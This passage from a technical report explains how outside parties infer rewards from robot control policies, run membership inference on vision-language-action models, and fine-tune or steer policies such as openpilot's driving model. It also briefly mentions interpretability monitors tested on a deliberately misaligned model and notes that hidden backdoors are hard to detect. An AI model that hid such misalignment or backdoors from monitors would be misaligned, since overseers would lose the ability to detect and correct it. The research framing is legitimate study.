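None of these experiments recovered a reward. Taufeeque and colleagues already knew the reward for Sokoban, which was −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and 10 for finishing the level. They looked for activations that held the value of each possible plan and didn't find any. The network may compute such values in a form they missed, or it may not compare plans at all.

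Better tools for inspecting weights wouldn't fully reveal a policy's reward, because different rewards can produce the same policy. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since every policy then has the same return, and doubling any reward that qualifies gives another that does. Methods for inferring rewards therefore need extra assumptions to choose one.

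A more awkward case is potential shaping. Let s be the current state, s′ the next state and R the original reward. Φ (phi) is any function that gives each state a number. The new reward is:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a corridor has three positions, A, B and G, and the task ends at G. The discount γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for reaching G. The function Φ is 5 at B and 0 at A and G.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
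|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

The original return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The shaped return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. Going to G is still best under the shaped rewards, although anyone who saw only those rewards would think that the maker wanted the robot at B and was punishing it for reaching G. From B, going straight to G earns −4, while waiting for one step first earns −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1. Under the original reward, the returns are 1 and 0.9, so waiting lowers the return by 0.1 in both cases.

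This works for any Φ because the added terms cancel. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. If Φ is zero at the end of the task, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The robot's actions don't affect that term, so it can't change which policy is best. Watching the robot in more situations doesn't help either, because the terms cancel whatever the machine's physics.

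Imperfections in real policies add another ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the maze policy would probably infer a reward for going to the top-right corner, because the method can't distinguish a mistake from a preference without information about how good the policy is.

### Continuing the original training

An outside party that has inferred a reward may want to use it to continue the maker's training. If the inferred reward differs from the original only by potential shaping, the best policy is the same. But other parts of the training pipeline, especially the critic, depend on the exact reward.

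Suppose a leaked checkpoint includes the critic for the corridor. It correctly values B at 1 under the original reward. The outside party now trains with the shaped reward. At B, the algorithm adds the immediate reward to the critic's discounted value for the next state:

- waiting at B: −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4
- moving to G: −4 + 0.9 × 0 = −4

Waiting now looks much better than finishing the task, and training will push the policy toward waiting until the critic has adjusted to the new reward. By then the policy may have lost some of what it had learned. It is safer to train a new critic on the new reward before changing the policy.

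Shaping can also affect how quickly a policy learns. The shaped reward gives the robot feedback on its first step, while the original gives none until the robot reaches G. This hardly matters in a corridor with three positions, but on a long task it might determine whether training works at all, so makers often add terms to the reward.

Other inferred rewards fit the recordings but fail as soon as something changes. An extreme example is a reward of 1 whenever the torque matches what the old policy would have produced. This reward explains the old policy's behaviour perfectly, but if the owner has fitted a weaker motor, it would train the robot to repeat torque commands that no longer keep it upright. The owner needs to know what the old torques were meant to achieve, and would usually do better to write a new reward based on the task itself, such as staying upright and moving forward.

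### Traces of the training data

A policy can reveal something about its training without any special attack. The input statistics, if they survive, show roughly which states the policy trained in. For example, an average forward speed of 2.5 metres per second with a spread of 0.5 would suggest that the hopper trained mostly at speeds between 1.5 and 3.5 metres per second. Behaviour can also give clues. The maze policy tends to go to the top-right corner because that is where the cheese was during training. Grant and colleagues cite research showing that π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, links the names of objects to where they stood in the demonstrations.

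Membership inference is the narrower task of determining whether a particular record was in the training data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, present the first systematic study of it on these models. They divided sets of simulated robot demonstrations in half, fine-tuned models on one half, and tried to tell the two halves apart.

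Their simplest method needs only the model's outputs. It gives the model the image and instruction from a record and compares the model's action with the recorded one. If the recorded action is 0.40 and the model outputs 0.41, the error is 0.01, which is small enough to suggest that the model trained on that record. For OpenVLA, a record from the training half had a smaller error than one from the other half about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For another model, π0-FAST, the figure was 97%.

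Whole demonstrations were easier to identify because the evidence adds up over many steps. On OpenVLA, averaging the errors over each demonstration separated the two halves almost perfectly. Measuring only how smoothly the model's output changed from one step to the next worked nearly as well, and it didn't require the recorded actions. The researchers reasoned that a model reproduces familiar demonstrations more steadily. The smoothness test was much less reliable on π0-FAST, where it averaged only 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

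The signal appeared early in fine-tuning. On one set of tasks, the single-step test on OpenVLA scored 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. OpenVLA's success rate on the tasks also rose, from 60% after 1,000 steps to around 70% later, so stopping early would protect the data but make the robot less capable. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them made the test less accurate but badly damaged the robot's performance.

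Membership inference could help someone who suspects that a maker used their recordings without permission. It is less useful for rebuilding a training set, because the person testing must already have the records. False alarms are also a problem when the maker used few of the records being tested. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unused records, the test caught 70% of the training records for OpenVLA. If someone checked 10,000 single-step records, of which the maker had used 10, the test would find about 7 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 100 others. Testing whole demonstrations should reduce this problem considerably.

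These results also come from favourable conditions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on roughly 200 demonstrations for each set of tasks, repeated many times, which encourages memorisation. They did not test the much larger collections used for initial training. The hopper policy, by contrast, learned from simulated steps that it generated itself, so no outsider is likely to have a candidate record to check. The weights also can't hold much of the data, because a million steps of training would produce 11 million sensor readings and the policy has only 69,635 parameters.

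Less is known about other ways of recovering a robot's training data. Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews of robot security covered attacks and defences much more than privacy.

### How far interpretability reaches now

Much of the progress in interpretability comes from research on language models, but even these have proved hard to explain completely. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, long aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are making better progress, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though these aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had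 described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of these translation tools, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two language models. The first is trained to describe an activation in words, and the second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool could find the problem without seeing the training data, which an outside party would also lack. However, both models start as copies of the network under study, so that network must be able to write text. The method might carry over to vision-language-action models, which contain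 a language model, but not to the hopper policy.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanation. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued that individual units are much easier to understand than most people had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns against treating such figures as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding the parts of a network can guarantee understanding the whole, because units may do something unexpected in combination.

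Small control policies are easier to inspect than large networks, but few of their units are likely to match a concept people have a word for. An accident investigator may not need a full explanation of the network. To find out whether it detected an obstacle before a crash, the investigator can use a probe to test whether its activations contained information about the obstacle, and an intervention to test whether that information affected the steering. Both methods require knowing what to look for, so a hidden backdoor is much harder to find this way because the investigator doesn't know what triggers it.

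## How is a policy retrained once its weights are in hand?

An outside party with a policy's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, with ordinary training software, but must supply their own objective, tests, and data or practice environment. Replacing these parts is most of the work, and a mistake in any of them can leave the machine worse than before.

A well-documented example is openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose maker, Comma.ai, publishes the driving model's weights but not its training pipeline. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, tried to reproduce the model from scratch. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, retrained a later version from its published weights.

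### Checking the rebuilt network

The outside party first checks that the rebuilt network reproduces the machine's recorded behaviour, by feeding it recorded observations and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. If the original hopper policy returned torques of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7 for an observation, the rebuilt one should return the same numbers to within rounding error.

A larger difference often means that the inputs are wrong. Suppose the policy expects the torso's angular velocity in radians per second, but the rebuilt software supplies it in degrees per second. A reading of 0.5 becomes 28.6. If its first-layer weight is 0.2, this input adds 5.7 to a unit instead of 0.1, and probably outweighs the other ten inputs.

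Fine-tuning can hide this mistake. If the simulator also supplies the torso's angular velocity in degrees, training would gradually shrink the weights on that oversized input, and the policy might come to work well in simulation. It would then barely respond to the torso's turning speed on the real machine, which supplies radians. The recordings used for the check also need to include movement, because a robot standing still has an angular velocity of zero in either unit.

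Frame rate also matters. Chen and colleagues ran openpilot's original model on nuScenes, a public collection of city driving with only two usable frames a second, far fewer than the model was designed for. Its predicted positions 30 to 50 metres ahead were off by 11.4 metres on average, compared with 3.4 metres on highway recordings at 20 frames a second. The frame rate explains only part of the difference, because city driving is also harder to predict. The researchers' own network, trained separately on each collection, had an error of 6.5 metres on nuScenes and 2.3 metres on the highway recordings.

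The software that turns a policy's outputs into movement can matter just as much. Gao and colleagues tested the unchanged openpilot model in a simulator and scored its driving from 0 to 1. It scored 0.245 when the simulator's controller followed the model's planned positions directly, and 0.377 when their own software first worked out a safe speed along the planned path.

### Choosing a new objective

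The maker's reward is missing and the weights don't determine it, so the outside party has to write a new reward or collect examples of the desired behaviour.

A common reward for robot arms, −1 for every step until the task is complete, can favour a fast policy over a more reliable one. Suppose an attempt ends after 500 steps if the robot hasn't succeeded. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time, taking 100 steps when it does, has an average return of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−500) = −140. One that takes 60 steps but succeeds only 85% of the time gets −126, so training favours it. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with simulated arms in *OGPO*. Their policies quickly became faster, but the success rate then fluctuated on a task that required hanging up a tool precisely.

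The openpilot model could keep its lane and follow the car in front, but it couldn't turn at intersections. Gao and colleagues trained it only to steer better and left its speed control alone. Whenever the simulated car strayed, a program with access to the map calculated a path that would bring it back within two to three seconds, and they used this path as the training target. They also added a penalty for any planned path that brought the car within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another vehicle.

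### Demonstrations or trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning that starts from the old weights. It requires no reward or critic, and the machine doesn't have to try risky actions during training. But the policy learns only what the examples cover, and its small errors can still compound.

Reinforcement learning can find behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it needs a reward and many trials. The trials usually run in a simulator, which the outside party has to build or adapt. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, for example, the hopper may learn to push off so hard that it slips on the real floor.

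Gao and colleagues used supervised training and collected many of the examples with a version of DAgger, which corrects a policy in the states it reaches. They let the model drive through scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. The first of five rounds used 1,031 scenes, and the other four used 719 different scenes.

Training on recordings of human drivers raised the score from 0.377 to 0.766, and the five rounds added about 0.14. Most of this second gain came from the corrections, since removing them from the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Adding direct imitation of the human drivers in the training scenes lowered an earlier version's score by 0.071. The recording can be a poor guide once the model has left the human's path, because it shows what a driver did in a different position and at a different moment in the traffic.

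### Choosing which weights to change

Training every weight gives the most freedom but requires more memory and can damage abilities that the outside party wants to keep. Gao and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images, which has 352.9 million parameters, and trained only 5% of the model's total parameters.

The original model couldn't receive a route, so they also attached a small network that takes the route as input and adds its output to the image features. The weights in its last layer all started at zero, so the network had no effect at first and training began from the original behaviour. By the end, the trained weights had moved by only 3.9% from their published values.

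Low-rank adaptation is another way to train fewer numbers. It keeps the original table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

The hopper policy's middle layer has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. At rank 8, B is 256 × 8 and A is 8 × 256, so training changes 2,048 + 2,048 = 4,096 numbers. If B starts at zero, the network initially behaves exactly as before.

The price is that the weights can't all change independently. At rank 1, with a column B = (1, 2) and a row A = (3, 4), the change to a 2 × 2 layer is:

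| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 3 | 4 |
| Second unit | 6 | 8 |

The second row is twice the first, whatever the numbers in A. A higher rank allows more varied changes, but a low-rank update can still change behaviour a lot, since the numbers in A and B can be large. The method is most useful for large networks such as vision-language-action models. The hopper policy is so small that training all of its weights takes little compute.

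To retrain quantised weights, the outside party stores each one as an ordinary decimal during training so that small changes can add up. In the earlier 3-bit example, weights could change only in steps of 0.2. A typical training update might add 0.001 to a weight of 0.4, and rounding would immediately turn 0.401 back into 0.4. Stored as a decimal, the weight reaches 0.501 after 101 such updates and rounds to 0.6. The maker's original value of 0.33 is still lost, but this matters little because the deployed machine was already using 0.4. Rounding again after training can undo some of the improvement, so it is safer to include the rounding in training, as Kresse and Lampert did.

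### Why a fresh critic can ruin a good policy

An exported policy comes without the maker's critic, so an outside party who uses reinforcement learning usually starts with a randomly initialised one. In many algorithms, each weight in the policy changes in proportion to:

(slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes) × (slope of the action as the weight changes)

*Watch and Match* (2022) traces the problem to the first factor, which is meaningless until the critic has learned something. Suppose the original policy already outputs the best torque for the hopper's leg joint in some state, 0.4. An accurate critic has a slope of 0 there, so the policy doesn't change, but an untrained critic might have a slope of 0.3. If each update moves the torque by a tenth of the slope, ten updates take it to 0.7, and the robot may fall. The critic then learns mostly from falls, and the policy may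 lose its good behaviour before the critic's estimates become useful.

The usual remedy is to warm up the critic. *PIRLNav* (2023), which describes a rapid drop in performance when a navigation policy trains with a random critic, does this in two phases:

1. Freeze the policy, let it act, and train only the critic on the results.
2. Unfreeze the policy, raise its learning rate gradually, and train both.

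Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, tested warm-up without the old critic or training data, as an outside party would have to. During warm-up, the frozen policy occasionally took a random action so that the critic also trained on alternatives to the policy's usual choices. Without warm-up, fine-tuning failed completely on hard tasks. A warm-up of 5,000 steps helped but was too short. On the hopper, 5,000 steps would take 40 seconds, but random torques could easily make a real one fall.

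Warm-up can destabilise training. *Policy Decorator* (2024) describes runs in which this happened with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy's actions. The coefficient that sets the size of this reward grew out of control, as did the critic's error. Three of six runs still diverged when the researchers held the coefficient fixed during warm-up and then let it vary. Fine-tuning without warm-up worked better in that case.

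Losing the maker's critic may not matter much. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared inherited critics with fresh ones on simulated arm tasks. After a warm-up lasting 0.5% of the training steps, the fresh critics matched or beat the inherited ones. On one puzzle task, the success rate was about 70% with a fresh critic and below 40% with an inherited one. However, the policies paired with the two kinds of critic had also been trained differently, so the critic may not explain the whole difference. The warm-up also used the original dataset, which an outside party wouldn't have.

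*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) shows that newly collected data can replace the original dataset, but its method keeps the old critic. Xiao and colleagues used neither the original dataset nor the old critic.

The inherited critics in these comparisons were trained on fixed datasets, which tends to make them underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Makers who train in simulation usually have critics that learned by trial and error. Xiao and colleagues found that such critics led to faster improvement than one trained on a fixed dataset, so a maker's critic may be more useful than the comparison by Li and colleagues suggests.

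### Forgetting, and a penalty for change

Even with a good critic, fine-tuning can destroy abilities that the policy isn't currently using. The same weights affect its behaviour in many states, so a change that improves it in one state can worsen it in another. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed this with a simulated arm that had to complete four tasks in a row. The original policy could do the last two but not the first two. While learning the first two, it forgot the others, and it ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch.

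They found the same problem in NetHack, a dungeon game. The original policy rarely got past the first level, so fine-tuning gave it little practice at later ones. Before fine-tuning, they had trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen, but this didn't prevent forgetting.

| Training | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
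| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing important weights | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changed actions, in states from recorded expert games | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changed actions, in states the new policy visits | 10,588 |

The two most successful methods penalise the policy for acting differently from the original. With π₀ as the original policy and π as the new one, the objective is to maximise:

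expected return − β × average over states of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both policies draw a torque from bell curves with the same width σ, centred on a₀ and a, then KL is (a − a₀)²/(2σ²), so doubling the change in torque quadruples the penalty. If σ is 0.1 and the new policy moves one torque from 0.4 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. With β = 0.1, making this change in every state adds a penalty of 0.05, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than 0.05.

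A deployed policy often outputs only the centre of the curve, so the outside party has to choose σ as well as β. Choosing a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would cut the penalty to a quarter.

The results also depend on which states the penalty is applied in. In NetHack, the best results came from applying it in the states that the new policy visited. An outside party can do this, because it requires only the old weights and the new training runs. The same method failed on the four arm tasks because it also held the policy to the original's poor behaviour on the first two. The researchers instead ran the original on the last two tasks, stored 10,000 samples, and applied the penalty only to those. The resulting policy completed all four tasks 80% of the time. An owner could make similar recordings before retraining a machine, as long as the machine can reach the situations that matter.

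A permanent penalty for deviating from the original policy can keep the retrained policy from surpassing it. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that Atari-playing agents stopped improving early under a constant penalty but kept improving when it was gradually removed. In their best NetHack runs, Wołczyk and colleagues also halved the penalty about every 35,000 training steps.

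### Fine-tuning diffusion policies

The refinement steps in diffusion policies, and in the closely related flow policies, make them awkward to train with a critic. Sending the critic's slope back through every step can make the updates explode. OGPO, the method of Patil and colleagues, avoids this by generating several possible actions and comparing them:

1. Run the policy on the robot and store what happens.
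2. Train several critics on the stored data.
3. For each stored state, generate a group of possible actions without moving the robot, and score them with the critics.
4. Make the refinement steps that led to above-average actions more likely, and the others less likely.

If three possible actions score 5, 6 and 10, their average is 7, so their advantages are −2, −1 and +3. The policy shifts towards the third. Generating these actions takes only computation, while moving a robot takes time and wears it out, so the policy learns more from each real step.

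Inaccurate critics can still push the policy towards worse actions. One version of OGPO therefore changes the probability of an action only if all the critics agree on whether it is better or worse than average. It then uses their most cautious estimate. For example, advantages of 3, 1 and 2 count as 1, while advantages of −1, 2 and 1 count as 0. This version greatly reduced the usual drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning. It also stabilised training from camera images, where the basic method had failed to improve the policy.

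Patil and colleagues used OGPO to retrain cloned policies that succeeded at most half the time, without giving it any of the original demonstrations. The retrained policies reached almost complete success on several simulated arm tasks. DPPO, an earlier method for full fine-tuning, took about ten times as long to reach the same success rates on two of these tasks. On most of the arm tasks, OGPO also beat methods that steer or correct a frozen policy, but it did less well with a simulated 24-joint hand.

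OGPO needs only the policy and an environment, so its setup is close to an outside party's position. But the researchers had simulators with the right physics and an automatic way to detect when each task was complete. Someone working on a closed product would have to build both the simulator and the detector.

### Testing the result

The maker's tests are missing too, so the outside party needs to run the original policy through a new set of tests before changing it. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the original policy had the same failures as the retrained one. The tests should cover the ability that retraining is meant to improve and others that it isn't meant to change.

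People retraining a policy also need to let it control the machine or a simulation of it. Gao and colleagues compared related versions of their driving model. The version trained longest on human recordings predicted human paths more accurately than the others, but when it drove, it was at fault for more collisions and road departures.

Gao and colleagues repeatedly used their 433 main test scenes to choose between versions, so the final score on those scenes may be slightly too high. A version from the same project came third in an Nvidia challenge with hidden test scenes, and the final model also improved on the original in two other simulators. These results are stronger evidence that the gains are real. All of these tests used simulated or recorded driving, and none put the retrained model on a road.

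### Two attempts on openpilot

In 2022, Chen and colleagues had the openpilot model's weights and structure, and the code that processed its inputs and outputs. Comma.ai said it had trained the model on a million minutes of driving, but had released only a small part of this. The researchers had to replace several things:

- **Data.** Their larger collection contained about 2,000 minutes of highway driving, or 0.2% of what Comma.ai said it had used.
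- **Loss.** They followed hints in a Comma.ai blog post. The network predicts five possible paths, and training improves the one most like the human driver's path and raises its confidence.
- **Inputs.** They used standard colour images instead of the camera format that openpilot uses.
- **Outputs.** The original produces 6,609 numbers describing the planned path, lane lines, other vehicles and more. Public data lacked labels for most of these, so the new network predicted only the five paths, which takes 500 numbers.

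On the highway recordings, the new network's predictions were about as accurate as the original's close to the car and more accurate further away. At 20 to 30 metres, for example, its average error was 1.6 metres, compared with 2.3 for the original. But its paths were jerkier, with acceleration changing about twice as fast on average. The new network had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other recordings from the same highway.

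The new network lacked some of the original's outputs, so when Chen and colleagues installed it on openpilot's device, they had to keep the original running beside it to supply them. In the road test, both networks made predictions but neither controlled the car.

They also fine-tuned the original weights on the city recordings. These are the average errors in metres:

| Distance ahead | Original | New network | Original after fine-tuning |
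|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.39 |
| 10–20 m | 5.80 | 4.39 | 3.57 |
| 20–30 m | 8.54 | 5.25 | 4.78 |
| 30–50 m | 11.36 | 6.51 | 6.25 |

Within 10 metres, the fine-tuned model's error was 31% lower than the new network's. The advantage of the old weights was small at long distances, and Chen and colleagues considered it insignificant. But errors close to the car probably matter more, because openpilot makes a new plan many times a second.

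Gao and colleagues got much better results from the old weights in 2026. The original model failed 247 of their 433 test scenes by crashing, leaving the road or straying from the route, and the retrained one failed about 35. The score rose from 0.377 to 0.907. The final training took about one hour on one graphics card, and the whole process, including the simulated driving, took about 36 hours. Chen and colleagues' network had taken about 120 hours to train on eight cards, but the hardware and tasks were too different for a close comparison.

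Much of the retrained model's safety came from the original model's estimate of the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, which Gao and colleagues deliberately preserved. Ordinary code uses this estimate to limit the car's speed. Removing that limit raised the number of scenes with front collisions from 15 to 76. The number was about 15 both before and after the rounds of simulated driving when the limit was in place, so those rounds improved the steering but not the car's ability to avoid front collisions. The simulator is also a poor place to learn how to deal with traffic, because its other vehicles replayed recorded movements without reacting.

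### When starting afresh is better

Old weights are most useful when they come from training that the outside party can't reproduce. Openpilot's image processing, for example, was trained on far more driving than either research group could collect. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar advantage in reusing a policy for steering high-altitude balloons that had taken 40 days to train. None of the policies they trained from scratch in 10 to 12 hours matched it, and fine-tuning the old weights gave the best result.

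In their Atari experiments, an agent that had already trained for 200 million frames needed only 20 million more to match a better algorithm trained from scratch for 400 million. They had to lower the learning rate, because fine-tuning at the original rate brought no improvement. They had an advantage over someone with only an exported policy, because they also had the agent's stored experience and a network that estimated the value of each action.

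Reusing old weights can also limit performance. Fine-tuning normally keeps the old architecture, and on Atari a larger, more modern network trained from scratch overtook the fine-tuned agent within 25 million frames. On a simulated humanoid, prolonged fine-tuning made the policy worse, possibly because the network had lost some of its ability to learn.

A new network can sometimes learn the old behaviour without the old weights. Agarwal and colleagues trained the larger Atari network to imitate the old agent at first, then let it learn more and more from its own experience. After 50 million frames, it performed nearly as well as the same network trained from scratch for 100 million frames. An outside party could do this with query access to the old policy.

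For a small policy like the hopper's, the old weights save little computing. Zhuang and colleagues trained theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics card. Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward whether it starts from old weights or new ones, and once an owner has built these, training a new policy may be simpler than recovering the old one. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the machine has changed only slightly, such as by getting a weaker replacement motor, or if the old policy works in conditions the owner can't simulate.

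## Can behaviour be changed without touching the weights?

An outside party can often change what a machine does while leaving its policy frozen, with all its weights as they were. There are three places to intervene:

- **The output.** A small second network adds a correction to each action before it reaches the motors.
- **The random noise.** A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action, so a second network can choose the noise.
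- **The input.** The outside party alters the observation or instruction that the policy receives.

These methods suit someone who can query a policy but can't access its internals. The deployed hopper policy uses no random noise, so only its input and output are available.

### Adding a correction to the action

In residual learning, the final action is the old action plus a learned correction. Suppose the hopper's new leg motor delivers only 80% of the torque it should. When the old policy outputs 0.4, the correction should be 0.1, because 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and 80% of 0.5 is 0.4. When the old policy outputs 0.9, the motor would need a command of 1.125, which is above the limit of 1, so no correction can fully make up for the weak motor.

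The correction network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats the old policy as part of the environment, so the old policy's architecture doesn't matter.

The main difficulty is that an untrained network outputs random corrections. On a precise task, these may keep the robot from ever succeeding, and if the only reward is for success, the network has nothing to learn from. To address this, *Policy Decorator* keeps every correction between −α and α and leaves most actions uncorrected at first. The share of corrected actions rises steadily from zero to 100% over a chosen number of steps. If that number is 100,000, about a quarter of actions are corrected around step 25,000.

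The tests covered eight simulated tasks for robot arms and hands, including one that required inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance. The old policies were imperfect imitations of demonstrations. With corrections, they succeeded almost every time when given positions and speeds as inputs, and the method also worked with camera images. Without the two restraints, residual learning improved only three of the six diffusion policies tested. The corrected robots kept the smooth motion of the old policies, while policies trained by reinforcement learning alone were jerky.

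The right limit on the corrections, α, depends on the task. Values from 0.03 to 0.1 worked for stacking cubes, and values from 0.1 to 0.5 worked for pushing a chair. All of these results come from simulation.

### Choosing the noise

A diffusion policy normally draws fresh noise for each decision, so it can act differently in the same state. In many of these policies, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. If s is the state and w the noise, the action is then a fixed function of the two:

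a = f(s, w)

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose w. They call the method diffusion steering. It turns the original decision problem into a new one:

| | Original problem | Steering problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees | State s | State s |
| What it chooses | Action a | Noise w |
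| What determines the next state | s and a | s and f(s, w) |
| Reward | r(s, a) | r(s, f(s, w)) |

The steering problem has the same form as the original problem, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The algorithm also doesn't need to backpropagate through the refinement steps.

Suppose an arm has to reach past an obstacle, and its policy takes a single number as noise. A negative number makes the arm go left (an action of −0.5) and a positive number makes it go right (0.5), because demonstrators of the task went both ways. If someone now blocks the right side, the unsteered policy fails half the time. A steering network can learn to choose negative numbers so that the arm goes left.

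Many noise values lead to nearly the same action, which can save trials. If the arm has already gone left with w = −0.3, the outside party can query the policy with w = −1.2, see that the action is the same, and conclude without moving the arm again that this noise value is equally good. Wagenmaker and colleagues use two critics for this. One learns the value of real actions from trials, and the other learns the value of noise by querying the policy and copying the first critic's estimates. On one simulated task, this halved the number of steps needed.

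They also tested steering on real robot arms. The first row of the table is for a policy trained on only 10 human demonstrations. The other two rows are for π0, a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | About 40 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
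| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The improvement with the spoon is small enough to be chance, but the other two improvements are large. On the cube task, a standard algorithm that learned a new policy from the same 10 demonstrations and its own practice failed all 10 tests, even when a person corrected it during training.

### Steering someone else's model

Diffusion steering only requires choosing the state and the noise and seeing the resulting action. Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that people could therefore adapt proprietary models through an online interface, without access to the weights. In their real-world tests, π0 ran on a remote server and the steering network trained on a local graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while low-rank fine-tuning of π0 needs at least 22.5 gigabytes.

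However, the interface must let the user choose the noise, so this method can't steer a policy whose interface accepts only images and an instruction and draws the noise itself. Beyond noise and actions, the steering network in the real-world π0 tests also received 2,048 numbers from inside π0 as a summary of the scene. In simulation, it used its own small image network instead, so the internal numbers may not be essential.

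*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) describes steering a closed-source model with 3 billion parameters on a humanoid robot. The robot had to put a screwdriver on a plate, but often grasped the thin shaft instead of the handle. Its success rate rose from 2 in 10 to 6 in 10, but with so few trials, the true rates could be anywhere from 6% to 51% before steering and from 31% to 83% after it. All three researchers have ties to XPENG Robotics, so they may not have been outsiders adapting another company's model.

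The method first finds which changes to the noise affect the action most. For simulated policies with 28 noise numbers, this meant nudging each number in turn in 64 states, which takes 64 × (28 + 1) = 1,856 queries. The steering network then controlled only the eight most influential combinations of these numbers, and the rest stayed random. On one task, this gave 84% success, compared with 35% for eight combinations chosen at random. But each result comes from a single trained network, and controlling 16 combinations gave just 13% success, so the exact figures are unreliable.

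### Do you need a steering network at all?

Using one well-chosen noise vector for every decision can sometimes work as well as a trained steering network. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) test many vectors over several episodes each and keep the best. The robot still reacts to its surroundings because the policy still receives new observations.

In tests separate from the search, the best vector beat ordinary random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. On a real robot arm, success at picking up a block rose from 80% to 98% after 150 search episodes, and success at pushing a cup rose from 40% to 100%, though in only ten test episodes. Some searches in simulation were far larger, using up to 5,000 vectors and 100 starting situations.

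These results also show that diffusion steering can fail when it has to control many noise numbers. In simulation, π0 plans 50 actions at a time and uses 32 noise numbers for each, or 1,600 in total. Wagenmaker and colleagues had steered it by choosing only 32 numbers and repeating them for all 50 actions. When Patil and colleagues let the steering network choose all 1,600, it did not improve on the original policy. Random search over the 1,600 numbers did about as well as steering with repeated noise.

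Random search works with so many noise numbers because its success depends only on what fraction of vectors are good. On one π0 task, more than half of 200 random vectors beat ordinary noise, compared with 2.5% on a simpler policy with only 28 noise numbers. The researchers accept that a well-tuned steering network may still do better, since it can choose different noise in different states.

### Very large noise inputs

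World-action models predict a video of what will happen along with the robot's actions, starting from noise for both. In one of these models, Cosmos3-Edge, the video noise has 506,880 numbers. Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRN* that changing the video noise altered the actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as changing the action noise did in the three models they tested.

Steering this noise is hard because there are so many numbers to choose and the noise must have the right length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Random noise with N numbers nearly always has a length close to √N, about 712 here. Cosmos3-Edge failed when the length was more than 5% off. Ordinary diffusion steering produced video noise with 0.3% of the normal length and never succeeded.

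Liu and colleagues have the steering network choose only 32 numbers, which a fixed random table expands into a full-size direction d of length 1. They then mix this with fresh random noise ε:

z = √(1 − s²)·ε + s·√N·d

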